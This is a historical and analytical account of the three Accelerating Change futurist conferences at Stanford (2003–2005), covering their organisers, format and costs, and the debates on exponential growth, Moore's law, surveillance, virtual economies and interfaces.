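# The Accelerating Change conferences at Stanford, 2003 to 2005

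## Who organised the conferences, how they were run and what came after them

Accelerating Change was a series of three weekend conferences at Stanford University. The futurist John Smart ran them through a small nonprofit, and about 300 people came each year to hear technologists, scientists, investors and writers discuss where fast-moving technology might lead. The organisers' archive page, the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Accelerating Change*, lists the dates and themes. The first conference, "Exploring the Future of Accelerating Change", took place on 12–14 September 2003. "Physical Space, Virtual Space, and Interface" followed on 5–7 November 2004, and "Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Amplification" on 16–18 September 2005.

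Accelerating change is the claim that technological change, or some measured part of it, keeps getting faster. The usual example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often extend the law to computing power or price, usually with a shorter doubling time. On the website for the second conference, the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Accelerating Change 2004* (2004), the organisers used 18 months and calculated that another 15 years would bring a thousandfold gain. Ten doublings in that time would give a gain of 1,024, but doubling every two years would give only about 180.

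The technological singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and makes what follows hard to predict. Its best-known statement is an essay that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Besides machines, Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, listed brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering and the computer emulation of scanned brains as routes to such intelligence. This range of routes explains why the 2005 theme paired artificial intelligence (AI) with intelligence amplification (IA). The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Strategic Insights in Accelerating Technological Change* (2005) defined AI broadly, as whatever improves the intelligence, capacity and autonomy of technology. IA uses technology to make people more capable, alone or in groups.

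### John Smart's organisation

Smart started a website, SingularityWatch.com, in 1999. *John Smart*, his contributor profile on Edge, an online forum for scientists and writers, describes it as the first site devoted to a fully multidisciplinary look at the subject. The Institute for Accelerating Change followed. *Understanding the Singularity*, Chou's notes on a talk Smart gave in May 2003, dates the institute to 2002, but the organisation's present website gives 2003. It may have started work in 2002 and incorporated the next year. In September 2003 it was based in Los Angeles and still used that name. By the time registration opened for the second conference, it had become the Acceleration Studies Foundation, the name it still has.

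Smart's co-producer in 2004 was Mark Finnern, who managed the collaboration area of the developer network at SAP, the German business software company. SAP was also the lead sponsor that year, according to the Acceleration Studies Foundation, and the opening reception in 2005 was held at its Palo Alto laboratory. A Segway dealer in Los Angeles provided two scooters in 2004, which attendees used to play a sort of polo in the lobby. The robot maker iRobot gave five Roomba vacuum cleaners as prizes the next year.

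Finnern had also founded the Future Salon in the San Francisco Bay Area, a monthly evening of talks and discussion, and he and Smart built a network of such groups from 2001. By June 2005 there were salons in Palo Alto, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and San Diego, and one inside the virtual world Second Life, where a single session of more than 50 people filled the local area to capacity. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Strategic Insights in Accelerating Technological Change* (2005) put the readership of the foundation's newsletter at 3,100. The conferences could therefore draw on a community that met throughout the year.

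### Smart's theory of acceleration

Smart traced accelerating change through the whole history of the universe, not just through faster chips. In the talk Chou heard, he began with the Big Bang, speaking to about 30 people in a Stanford dormitory lounge. He borrowed the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", which compresses the history of the universe into a single year, so that humans appear at the very end of December and science in the last few seconds. He then continued the pattern through a series of ages, each shorter than the one before. In his scheme, the industrial age lasts 180 years, to 1950, and the information age 70 years, to 2020. A "symbiotic" age of people and machines takes the next 30 years, and a decade of growing machine autonomy ends in the singularity around 2060.

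Smart argued that the process would not level off the way growth usually does. Living things stop growing in number, he said, because they run short of resources or because rivals of similar ability compete for the same niche. He thought computation escapes these limits because it keeps getting more efficient in its use of space, time, matter and energy. He also distinguished evolution, which he took to be random, from development, which he took to be predictable. On this view, the general direction of technological history is not an accident, though its details might be.

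Smart's theory is closer to a philosophy of history than to a scientific hypothesis. He chose the boundaries between the ages himself, and recent events nearly always look more worth separating than remote ones, so his choices may explain some of the apparent shortening of the ages. Before the first conference, he told Nanotechnology Now (2003) that "Accelerating change is a fact" and called it a "universal phenomenon". But in 2004 he titled an essay on its cosmic purpose "What I Believe But Cannot Prove", and the Acceleration Studies Foundation now writes that "science has yet to validate" the processes it believes are at work. The later wording describes the theory's status more accurately. The organisers did make narrower forecasts that could be tested. On the 2004 website, for instance, the foundation discussed a limit to chip miniaturisation around 2015 and expected computing to keep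 advancing through massively parallel machines.

People could take part without accepting the cosmic version. *The World's First Singularity Conference* (Emerson, 2003), a message publicising the first conference, offered a discount to readers of SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and similar subjects. The press release in the same message hardly used the word "singularity" and described a forum on "business and society's accelerating rate of change". Smart's questions in the release ranged from whether technology was becoming a learning system to how people might steer it towards solving social problems.

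### A conference weekend

Each programme consisted mostly of single talks. The organisers announced 24 speakers for 2003 and 42 for 2004. For the 2004 conference, the Acceleration Studies Foundation planned six keynotes and sorted the talks into science, technology, business and "humanism". Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil headed the list of speakers for 2005.

The conferences mixed talks with staged debates. In 2003 Kurzweil was scheduled to defend his view of exponential progress against the biologist Michael Denton and the innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi. The 2004 programme had three debates, one for each part of the theme, including one between the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier and the game designer Will Wright. The Acceleration Studies Foundation said it picked engaging speakers with opposing ideas for these debates and gave them a moderator.

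The Saturday dinner was the most unusual part of the design. Each table sat about eight people and carried a sign with one "challenge question", and guests chose a table by its question, first come, first seated. Emerson promised 20 to 30 questions in 2003, such as which technologies would do most for productivity over the next five years. The Acceleration Studies Foundation gave more detailed instructions for 2004. Guests would eat and talk freely for the first half of a 90-minute meal, then discuss the question for 45 minutes while someone took notes. Over dessert, a volunteer from each table could report to the whole room in a free-for-all called "Futuristically Incorrect". The organisers asked the press not to write up the table talk, which may have helped guests speak more freely but also meant that little public record of the discussions remains.

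Tech Night, a reception with demonstrations of new products, took place on Friday evenings. The Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab unveiled a program called Buddy Buzz there in 2004. The 2005 conference added small-group tutorials on foresight consulting, investment and Second Life, the last with staff from Linden Lab, Second Life's developer.

Attendees could also submit a "participant statement" beforehand, listing their interests, current projects and recommended reading, which the organisers would print in the conference handbook. The statements that the Acceleration Studies Foundation posted for 2004 included ones from a wireless broadband specialist, a Stanford law student, the founder of a cryptography start-up and a manager with a background in supply chains. The statements were voluntary and so may not represent the whole audience, but they show that it included people who were not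 enthusiasts. A teacher at Monterey Peninsula College named the continuing erosion of human dignity as the greatest risk of the next 30 years.

The organisers filmed the talks and sold them on DVD, at $99 for the 2004 set. IT Conversations, an online audio service run by Doug Kaye, released recordings from 2004 and 2005 as free podcasts. The 2004 talks came out a few at a time, and the one by Peter Norvig of Google appeared only around June 2005. Elon University's *'Imagining the Internet' at Stanford University* (2005) reports that a team from the North Carolina university recorded more than eight hours of interviews with speakers and attendees at the third conference.

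### The audience and what it paid

The only exact attendance figure is for 2004. Three weeks after that year's event, the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Strategic Insights in Accelerating Technological Change* (2004) reported 310 participants, 35 of them from the press. This was about 40 more than the year before, which puts the first conference at roughly 270. In June 2005 the foundation advertised more than 350 attendees for that year's conference, and in early September it advertised 300. Elon University wrote afterwards of "hundreds". The audience seems to have stayed about the same size, though in November 2004 the foundation had thought the event was on its way to becoming known as "the world's premiere futurist conference".

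A regular ticket in 2003 cost $395, or $495 at the door, and students paid $150. A $99 "virtual attendance" ticket included DVDs, written proceedings and web material. In 2004 the regular rate was $450, with an early rate of $350 and 40 student places at $150. The Acceleration Studies Foundation compared these rates with those of nine other conferences, from MIT's Emerging Technologies at $995 to the World Technology Summit at $2,950, and the archive page later described them as "one third to one fifth" of the going price. That range is imprecise, since $450 is nearly half of the lowest figure and less than a sixth of the highest. The result also depended on which conferences were chosen, and most of them were for executives and investors. TransVision, the yearly meeting of the World Transhumanist Association, charged between $100 and $150 in the same year. Accelerating Change was cheap for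 a business conference but expensive for a gathering of futurists, and the organisers wanted to attract both audiences. *Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) invited anyone with an interest in or responsibility for forecasting, investing, strategic planning or policy analysis.

According to the Acceleration Studies Foundation, three groups arranged to hold their own meetings alongside the 2005 conference: the FBI's Futures Working Group, the American Cancer Society's Futuring and Innovation Center, and members of Omidyar.net, an online community linked to the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. A 2006 biography of Smart names him as a member of the FBI group.

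### After 2005

There was no fourth conference. The Acceleration Studies Foundation still describes the series as "on hiatus since 2005", gives no reason, and invites readers to sign up for news of the next one. The closest it comes to an explanation is on the front page of its website, where it writes that it turned "back to research" in 2008, with the emergence of the Singularity Summit in 2006 and of "fellow organizations" such as the Association of Professional Futurists and Singularity University.

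This is a weak explanation of why the conferences stopped. The turn to research came more than two years after the last conference, and the Association of Professional Futurists dates from 2002, before the first. The foundation was also writing long afterwards, and its account is not fully reliable. It places Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, at the 2005 conference, but a speaker list on a blog, *Accelerating Change 2004* (2004), has him there a year earlier, and the foundation's own list for 2005 omits him. Staffing may have played a part, since the executive director, Iveta Brigis, was leaving for business school in the autumn of 2005 and the foundation was looking for a successor that summer, but the foundation doesn't make this link. Elon University's 2006 biography of Smart still called the conference "annual", so the organisers had perhaps not yet decided to stop.

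Their next project was the Metaverse Roadmap, a study of how virtual worlds, digital maps of the real world, augmented reality and lifelogs (continuous personal recordings) might develop over 20 years. It took up the subject of the 2004 conference and began with a meeting of 40 people at the research institute SRI on 5–6 May 2006. Several people from the conferences worked on it. Jerry Paffendorf, who had directed the 2004 conference, co-wrote *Metaverse Roadmap* with Smart, Cascio and others. Randal Moss, whose American Cancer Society group had met alongside the 2005 conference, was a contributor.

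A week after the SRI meeting, on 13 May 2006, the first Singularity Summit took place in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium as a free, one-day event. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a press release circulated by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, names Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program as host. The sponsors included the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000 to work on safe AI. Smart's foundation was not a sponsor, but Smart was listed as a speaker. So were Kurzweil, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the investor Steve Jurvetson, all of whom the Accelerating Change organisers had announced for their 2003 conference.

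The two events also shared an organiser, Tyler Emerson, who was vice president of Smart's institute in September 2003 and helped to organise the first conference. The Singularity Institute announced Emerson as its executive director on 4 March 2004, as Emerson reported in its bulletin. In 2006 Emerson was the institute's press contact for the Summit and was to moderate it with the investor Peter Thiel. The move came before two of the three Accelerating Change conferences and more than two years before the Summit. Emerson could plausibly have brought contacts and know-how to the Summit, but the move cannot by itself explain why Smart's series ended. The foundation mentioned the Summit's "emergence" but did not say that one event displaced the other.

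The Summit lasted longer than the Accelerating Change conferences. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Emerson left the Singularity Institute in early 2009, and the Summits continued until 2012, when the institute sold them to Singularity University.

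## The 2003 conference and the dispute over exponential growth

John Smart's institute opened its first conference with a debate about the idea behind it. Ray Kurzweil was to present the "law of accelerating returns" and then debate two invited critics, the biologist Michael Denton and Ilkka Tuomi, an innovation researcher at a European Commission institute in Seville who had earlier spent 14 years at Nokia. The organisers had planned to bring Kurzweil in from Boston by 3D telepresence, but the system failed completely, and someone in the audience called out that technology was decelerating. Kurzweil presumably joined some other way, because an attendee who blogged from the conference described a three-way fight. They argued partly about whether machines were becoming lifelike, and much of the rest was squabbling over PowerPoint graphs.

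The Acceleration Studies Foundation lists no podcasts for 2003, so the debaters' own writings are the best guide to what divided them.

### Kurzweil's law

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's thesis that evolutionary processes, including technology, progress exponentially because each stage supplies tools for the next. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes two feedback loops. In the first, people use the best products of one generation to make the next. Restating the law for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil wrote that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now design new ones on computers that work out many of the details. In the second, a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more resources, which speeds it up further. Kurzweil concluded that the rate of exponential growth itself grows, and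 called this "double" exponential growth.

Kurzweil traced the process back to the origin of life. Primitive cells took billions of years to evolve, the main innovations of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. Technology then replaced genetic evolution as the main source of change. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, but by 2001, in his account, a change on the scale of the World Wide Web took only a few years. Kurzweil chose which events to count as steps, so his history has the same weakness as Smart's sequence of ages.

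Kurzweil's evidence from computing is stronger because it has a unit of measurement. He took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and then to one year. The trend continued through five successive technologies: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and another technology to take over, so its failure would not have refuted him.

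### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil predicted in his 2001 essay that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the then-current rate. He repeated the figure four months before the conference in *Understanding the Accelerating Rate of Change* (2003), an interview with the consultant Christopher Meyer.

The number follows roughly from his premise that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. After *t* years the rate is 2^(*t*/10) times the present one. Over a century, this adds up to (10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years of progress at the present rate. Kurzweil seems to have counted each decade at the rate reached by its end, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. The same method reproduces his claim that the next 25 years would bring a century of progress: 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100. On a smooth curve, that would take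 30 years.

In *How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten calculated that Kurzweil's 20,000 years implied growth of 7% a year, or a doubling every ten years. (The exact answer is nearer 7.5%.) He then applied this rate to the past. If progress had always doubled every ten years, the decade from 1992 to 2002 would have brought as much of it as the previous million years, and Felten thought that no reasonable definition of progress could make this true.

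Kurzweil had a partial defence in double exponential growth, under which the doubling time would have been longer in the past. His own figures require this. At a constant ten-year doubling time, all of history adds up to only about 14 years of progress at today's rate, but he put the twentieth century alone at 25 such years in the essay and 20 in the interview. The defence doesn't help him much, though. If the rate doubled during the 1990s, that decade contributed about seven of the 20 or 25 years, or around a third of the century's progress. That leaves only about two-thirds for the other nine decades, which include the spread of electricity and the invention of the aeroplane.

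Felten's objection holds for "progress" but not for computing. When the number of transistors on a chip doubles in two years, those two years add as many transistors as all the years before, and nobody finds this absurd. Felten took progress to mean something like the advance of human knowledge, understanding or well-being, and Kurzweil offered no measure by which any of these doubles every decade.

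### Tuomi's case against Moore's law

Tuomi challenged the computing evidence itself, writing in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that no end to Moore's law was in sight because "it never accurately described developments in microelectronics". The online journal *First Monday* published the article in November 2002, ten months before the debate.

Much of it is a history of how the meaning of Moore's law changed. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of the research and development laboratories at Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year and would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years and began to plot the most complex chips instead of the most economical ones. To show that his first forecast had come true, he used a memory chip with 16,384 bits, which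 Intel stopped making within months. He treated it as if it had 64,000 components, which put it close to his target.

The popular doubling time of 18 months came from neither forecast. Moore told an interviewer, "I never said 18 months," and traced the figure to an Intel colleague who had combined the two-year rule with rising clock speeds. By the 1990s people were applying the 18-month figure to the processing power of chips, the power of whole computers, and the price of that power. Tuomi pointed out that each extension introduces new factors. Slow memory can hold back a fast processor, and prices depend on competition as well as engineering.

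Tuomi then checked the law against Intel's processors. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the first Pentium families. Counts then rose sharply when Intel moved additional cache memory, which packs transistors more densely, from separate chips onto the processor chip. This change took one Celeron processor from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a few months in 1998.

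This shows that the growth was uneven, but it is less damaging to Moore than Tuomi suggested. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, a doubling every 24 or 25 months. Moore's 1975 rule would have predicted about 52 million. The actual number was about a fifth lower, so the forecast was a good one for a nearly 19,000-fold increase. The 18-month rule would have predicted about 1.5 billion, so Tuomi did refute the version that most people were quoting.

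His price data contain a more important mistake. For desktop computers, he relied mainly on quality-adjusted price estimates by the economist Ernst Berndt and two colleagues, and he converted their yearly price falls into halving times. But he gave the time a price rising at the same rate would take to double, which is longer than the time a falling price takes to halve.

| Period and estimate | Yearly fall in price | Halving time according to Tuomi | Correct halving time |
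| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1976–1989, Berndt and colleagues | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994, Berndt and colleagues | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999, Berndt and colleagues | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| 1995–2000, Pakes | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

Tuomi concluded that the price of computing had never halved every 18 months. By Berndt's figures, correctly converted, the price fell faster than that in the late 1990s, and the halving time got shorter from one period to the next, as Kurzweil's theory predicts. The last row gives reason for caution, because the economist Ariel Pakes used a different method for nearly the same years and found a fall less than half as fast. Tuomi had good reason to write that economists did not know how to measure quality-adjusted computer prices.

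Even 16 months is slower than the one-year doubling Kurzweil reported, but a price index is meant to reflect the value of the whole machine, including its memory and disk, while Kurzweil counted only instructions per second. Tuomi thought instructions per second were a poor measure of useful power, partly because some instructions can handle far more data than others and partly because software uses up much of the gain. He quoted Moore's complaint that many tasks took longer on a 196-megahertz Pentium running Windows 95 than on an older 60-megahertz machine.

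Tuomi also argued that the growth had depended on demand. Moore's 1965 reasoning dealt only with manufacturing costs, as if customers would buy any number of chips. But the industry ran into the limits of demand several times. In the late 1960s chipmakers struggled to find complex products worth designing, until calculators and memory chips gave them simple ones with large markets. In the slump of 1984–85 demand was about a third of what customers had predicted, and Intel gave up its main memory business rather than spend $400 million on new factories. The personal computer and later the web then brought in new buyers.

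*Technological Acceleration*, a press release for the debate (Emerson 2003), summed up Tuomi's view as a claim that users had found new social uses for chips faster than engineers could improve them. Tuomi's article is less one-sided. Tuomi thought that manufacturers had pushed chips onto the market for decades with little regard for users' needs, and that inventions made outside the industry had repeatedly rescued the manufacturers.

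Transistor counts cannot settle this part of the disagreement. Kurzweil's second feedback loop, in which cheaper computing attracts more resources, works only if people keep finding uses for the computers. Kurzweil treated this as part of the law, while Tuomi saw it as a series of innovations that nobody could have predicted. Tuomi wrote that exponential growth "usually ends when it starts to matter", and in 2002 he thought computing was close to that point. This was premature, since chipmakers went on multiplying transistors for another two decades, but he was right that a long run of such innovations doesn't guarantee another. Kurzweil had the stronger case that computing had grown roughly exponentially, but Tuomi was more persuasive in denying that this growth amounted to a law.

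Tuomi didn't persuade the organisers. On the website for the next conference, *Accelerating Change 2004*, they still wrote that continually accelerating systems "avoid normal limits to exponential growth".

### Denton on proteins

Denton's objection would apply even if computing power grew forever. According to Emerson, Denton proposed that living proteins have emergent properties, which the whole has but its parts lack, and that technological systems will not easily model them and may never do so. He asked whether organisms contain something "vital" that must remain beyond technology's reach.

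Kurzweil's 2001 essay already outlined an answer. He expected engineers to reverse-engineer the brain and build intelligent machines on the same principles. If the brain's abilities emerge from the way its parts interact, a good enough copy of those interactions should have the same abilities. This assumes that the interactions can work in another material, which Denton doubted. But the burden of proof seems to lie with Denton. A protein's properties are hard to model because they are emergent, but that doesn't make modeling them impossible, and a machine may not need to reproduce a protein to do what a brain does.

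### Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology on the programme

John Koza's subject was genetic programming, which borrows a method from biology without copying any organism. A computer starts with a population of random programs, tests them on a task, and recombines the best ones to make the next generation. Emerson announced that Koza would present the latest evidence for "self-organizing machine intelligence" and a growing list of areas in which it matched or beat biological intelligence. The attendee's blog post breaks off just before a session on biologically modelled computing, where Koza was probably due to speak.

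Ben Goertzel, who ran the company Biomind, was due to speak on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. The organisers announced his talk in a release that Nanotechnology Now published as *Emerging Community Asks Big Questions About Accelerating Change* (2003). Goertzel expected faster hardware to help AGI take a leading role in technology over the next few decades. AGI would first speed up work in fields such as biotechnology, nanotechnology and fundamental physics, and its spread through them might then be the transition to a technological singularity. Kurzweil sees the singularity as the steep part of a curve that began with the first cells, whereas Goertzel's version depends on somebody building AGI.

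Two speakers were to cover molecular nanotechnology, Eric Drexler's proposal for manufacturing with machines that place matter with atomic precision. Drexler planned to explain the long-term goal, a "nanofactory", and the research most likely to reach it quickly and safely. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler chaired, was to discuss how to prevent deliberate abuse of the technology. According to Nanotechnology Now, the institute preferred open and cooperative international development and better public education. Countries that can see one another's work have less reason to fear a secret programme. However, openness also gives would-be abusers the same knowledge, so the strategy relies on the cooperating countries developing defences first.

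The organisers announced no comparable talk on danger from AI. The people involved knew of the subject, since Emerson soon left to run the Singularity Institute and Kurzweil had touched on it in the 2001 essay. Kurzweil wrote there that technological progress would "literally get out of our control" and that people would lose the illusion of having a hand on the plug. Yet he expected superhuman machines to look to ordinary people like "transcendent servants", because meeting human wishes would take only a trivial part of their intelligence. That would make it easy for the machines to be kind, but it gives no reason why they would want to be. Someone may have raised the point at the conference, but the advance publicity presented AI as an opportunity and nanotechnology as the technology with risks.

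Nick Bostrom, who later became well known for work on the dangers of AI, was on the programme. Emerson listed him as the author of *Anthropic Bias*, and the topics included "Observation Selection Theory". An observation selection effect arises when we can see some evidence only because we exist to see it. The idea bears on the conference's theme, whether or not Bostrom made the connection. Any creatures able to draw up a timeline of evolution will find a series of steps that leads to themselves, even if life on most planets never gets beyond single cells. The path from the first cells to computers is therefore weak evidence that evolution in general accelerates.

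The Acceleration Studies Foundation, still under its earlier name, also announced that the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson would talk about taking acceleration into account in investment decisions. The journalist Robert Wright would examine evidence that cooperation in human societies had accelerated too.

### Publicity and mockery

Online notices of the conference mostly repeated what the organisers had sent out. *Accelerating-change conference announced* (2003), on Kurzweil's news site KurzweilAI, gave readers a first chance to reserve seats. The group blog Boing Boing offered 5% off the price in *BB readers' discount for Stanford Singularity con* (2003) and thanked a "Tyler", presumably Emerson, for the item. In a message to the SL4 mailing list, Emerson went further and called the event the first singularity conference.

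In July, gui noir posted an enthusiastic notice, *Accelerating Change Conference*, on the technology news site Slashdot. It remarked that the academic world had last come close to these subjects at a symposium held by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Some readers were less welcoming. One asked whether academics were staying away because the conference was "flakey", and advised anyone worried about "grey goo", or runaway nanomachines, to fasten their tin-foil hat. Another mocked the "impressive collection of buzzwords" and joked that packing enough attendees into one place might produce an astronomical singularity. The suggestion that academics were staying away was only partly fair, since the speakers included Keith Devlin, the executive director of a Stanford research centre.

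These readers were judging an announcement two months before the event. The attendee who blogged from Stanford thought the discussions were worthwhile despite the poor sound system and the failed telepresence.

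## The 2004 conference on physical space, virtual space and interfaces

The second conference had much less to do with the singularity than the first. The organisers divided it into three themes, listed on the website *Accelerating Change 2004*. Physical space covered networks and machines, from wireless broadband to robots. Virtual space covered games, simulations, digital maps and online worlds. Interface covered search engines, databases, blogs and most other tools that connect people with their data. The singularity appeared on the site only as one of six "key questions". The Acceleration Studies Foundation sent out the final list of talks three days before the opening. No title on it contained the word "singularity", and only the titles of the talks by John Smart and the writer David Brin mentioned accelerating change.

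Much of the programme was practical. Shai Agassi, a board member of SAP, the lead sponsor, spoke about how companies could react faster to their markets. The investment adviser John Mauldin talked about stock market cycles and, according to one attendee's notes, told people to run from anyone who says "This time it's different".

Smart expected people to use computers through ordinary spoken or typed conversation, which he called a conversational user interface. In the Acceleration Studies Foundation's September newsletter, he wrote that its arrival, and its use inside realistic virtual worlds, might be the most important technological advance of the next fifty years. Tim Sibley of the language-processing company StreamSage was more cautious. The abstract of his talk, in the foundation's *Accelerating Change 2004 Debates* (2004), described computational linguistics as full of "exponentially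 hard problems" and disconnected efforts. This is a good objection to relying on Moore's law. If each extra word in a sentence doubles the work of analysing it, a computer that is twice as fast can handle only one more word in the same time.

### Brin and Templeton on surveillance

The first debate was about what to do as cameras and sensors spread. Brin, a physicist by training, had argued in his book *The Transparent Society* that nobody could stop the technology, and that citizens should instead insist on being able to watch the people watching them. If the police put cameras in the streets, for example, the public should have cameras in the police station, and the pictures should be on the internet. According to the Acceleration Studies Foundation's *AC2004 Speaker Links* (2004), he thought people in such a society could keep their privacy but would lose the anonymity of the Wild West.

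His opponent was Brad Templeton, chairman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. According to the programme, both men rejected the idea that people must choose between freedom and security, but Templeton doubted that transparency was the way to avoid that choice. He planned to ask whether people could escape pervasive surveillance, and whether they could watch the watchers without being seen.

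Only fragments of what the debaters said survive. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Speaker Slide Presentations* (2004) has slides from 21 speakers, but none from anyone who took part in the three debates. One attendee wrote down Templeton's line that "A watched population never boils" and took it to mean that people rarely misbehave in public. Templeton was a civil liberties campaigner, so he was more likely warning that people who are watched don't rebel either. Brin conceded that he had no objection to people protecting themselves "in the age of John Ashcroft", then the US attorney general.

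Cory Ondrejka, a vice president of Second Life's developer, Linden Lab, wrote the fullest first-hand account of the weekend, *Segway v. Roomba* (2004), on the Official Second Life Blog. He sympathised with Templeton but found most of Brin's arguments about where society was heading hard to dispute. He added that Second Life's residents used social norms to give one another privacy, even though total surveillance was technically possible there.

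Brin may well have been right about the cameras, but his remedy doesn't follow from that. Whoever runs a camera decides who sees the pictures. Forcing the police to share theirs would take about as much political strength as restricting the cameras, so a public too weak to protect its privacy would probably be too weak to get transparency. Equal knowledge also doesn't bring equal power. An officer who learns a citizen's secret can make an arrest, but a citizen who learns an officer's has to persuade a court or a newspaper to act. In *Privacy and Power*, the security expert Bruce Schneier later granted the mutual-disclosure argument "a glossy appeal" but objected that it ignores the inherent value of privacy. Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that markets, science and democracy all do better the more their participants know. This is a good reason to open up governments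 and companies, but a much weaker reason to open up private lives.

### Second Life and real money in virtual economies

Helen Greiner of iRobot described small networked robots that would explore buildings by themselves. During the next talk, Ondrejka logged in to Second Life over the hall's wireless network, built a room, bought appliances for it and programmed robots to explore it. He admitted that the simulation was not accurate. "Bits are so much easier than atoms!" he wrote, and he added a picture of the room to his own slides.

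He also argued this in his keynote, predicting an "inevitable shift" of production and community into digital worlds. Ondrejka (2006) developed the same themes at length in *Changing Realities*. In the physical world, making almost anything takes materials, energy and time, and making it cheaply takes mass production. Second Life instead gave its residents simple building blocks, called primitives, which one person could combine into complicated objects. Building tools alone had not been enough in earlier worlds. Users of Active Worlds, which opened in 1995, built a great deal with its tools, but the population dwindled because people had too little social or economic reason to keep building. Linden Lab tried to give residents a reason by letting them own the copyright in what they made.

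The September newsletter had an example of how fast this could be. A doctor and programmer who used the name Nash Baldwin had spent nine months simulating the hallucinations of schizophrenia on a stand-alone computer. The Second Life version took three weeks and, by his account, looked better. Ondrejka's case for cheap experiments was therefore good, but "inevitable" was too strong, because many of the things people most need, such as food and housing, are physical. Second Life had just over 10,000 users that September, and its chief executive, Philip Rosedale, was predicting a million within three years.

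The second debate was about whether players should be able to buy and sell virtual goods for real money. The organisers first planned a debate between Steve Salyer, president of the trading company IGE, and Jack Emmert, lead designer of the game *City of Heroes*. By the Sunday morning it had become a panel of four that Ondrejka moderated, and Emmert was no longer taking part. Salyer and Jamie Hale, who ran a currency exchange called Gaming Open Market, spoke for the traders. Brian Green of *Meridian 59* and Daniel James of *Puzzle Pirates* spoke for the developers.

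To show that the subject mattered, the Acceleration Studies Foundation had quoted a 2001 paper by the economist Edward Castronova on Norrath, the world of the game *EverQuest*. Castronova estimated that players there earned the equivalent of $3.42 an hour and that output per head was between Russia's and Bulgaria's. He also noted that one unit of Norrath's currency was worth more than a yen, but this doesn't measure wealth, since the size of a currency unit is arbitrary.

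Salyer told the audience that the trade in virtual items was worth $880 million and talked about running a business that broke the game publishers' licence agreements. Hale explained why his exchange dealt in Second Life's currency. According to Ondrejka's article, buyers were short of time, wanted to catch up with friends at higher levels or liked to show off. Green and James "played the role" of opponents, as Ondrejka put it, defending "the right to play" against turning games into markets. If players can buy a rare sword, owning one no longer shows what they have achieved.

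The two sides were partly talking about different products. In a game with levels and prizes, outside money lets some players skip the contest that the others came for. A world like Second Life has no contest to spoil, and payment gives people a reason to build. The developers therefore had a good case for banning trade in their own games, but not for banning it everywhere. Ondrejka was not a neutral moderator, since Linden Lab's business depended on such trade. The $880 million figure may also be unreliable. Ondrejka's article credits it to a post by Castronova a week before the conference, but Salyer had also used it at an earlier meeting on virtual worlds. It may have started with the traders, who had an interest in a large number.

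A blogger on Harvard's website, who posted from the hall on a handheld computer, found it funny to watch businessmen in their thirties discuss the antisocial behaviour of "swordbearing trolls". The blogger wished they would explain the exchange rates instead.

### Lanier and Wright on smarter interfaces

The conference closed with Jaron Lanier and Will Wright, the creator of *SimCity* and *The Sims*, discussing whether smarter interfaces make people more capable or let their abilities waste away. The organisers asked whether anyone still needed 1960s mathematics when calculators were everywhere, and whether to worry about "forty years" of declining mathematics, science and reading skills among young Americans. They gave no evidence for the decline, and if it did begin around 1964, it started before personal computers existed.

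Lanier had made his position clear beforehand in his essay "One Half of a Manifesto", which the organisers recommended to attendees. He warned that a set of beliefs built on artificial intelligence, evolutionary psychology and the worship of Moore's law might become part of the software that runs society and cause suffering for millions. In the programme, he wrote that computer people were starting to sound religious and should do the hard work of designing computers for the sake of people. The programme described Wright's games and awards but included no position from him.

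Wright and Lanier seem to have disagreed less than the billing suggested, since both made remarks that put human experience ahead of data. Wright said he would rather look at Jupiter through his own telescope than at pictures from the Hubble, because he liked knowing that photons from the planet were hitting his eye. Lanier said, "Bits don't mean anything", presumably because bits get their meaning from the people who interpret them.

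Wright had made a better case for augmentation in his talk that morning. He treated a game as a landscape of possibilities for the player to explore. According to Ondrejka, he wanted games to learn about each player and reshape the landscape to make the exploration harder and more personal. A calculator weakens its user's arithmetic by doing the work, whereas a game of Wright's kind would use its intelligence to give the player more to do. Whether an interface weakens people therefore seems to depend more on which parts of a task it leaves to them than on how smart it is.

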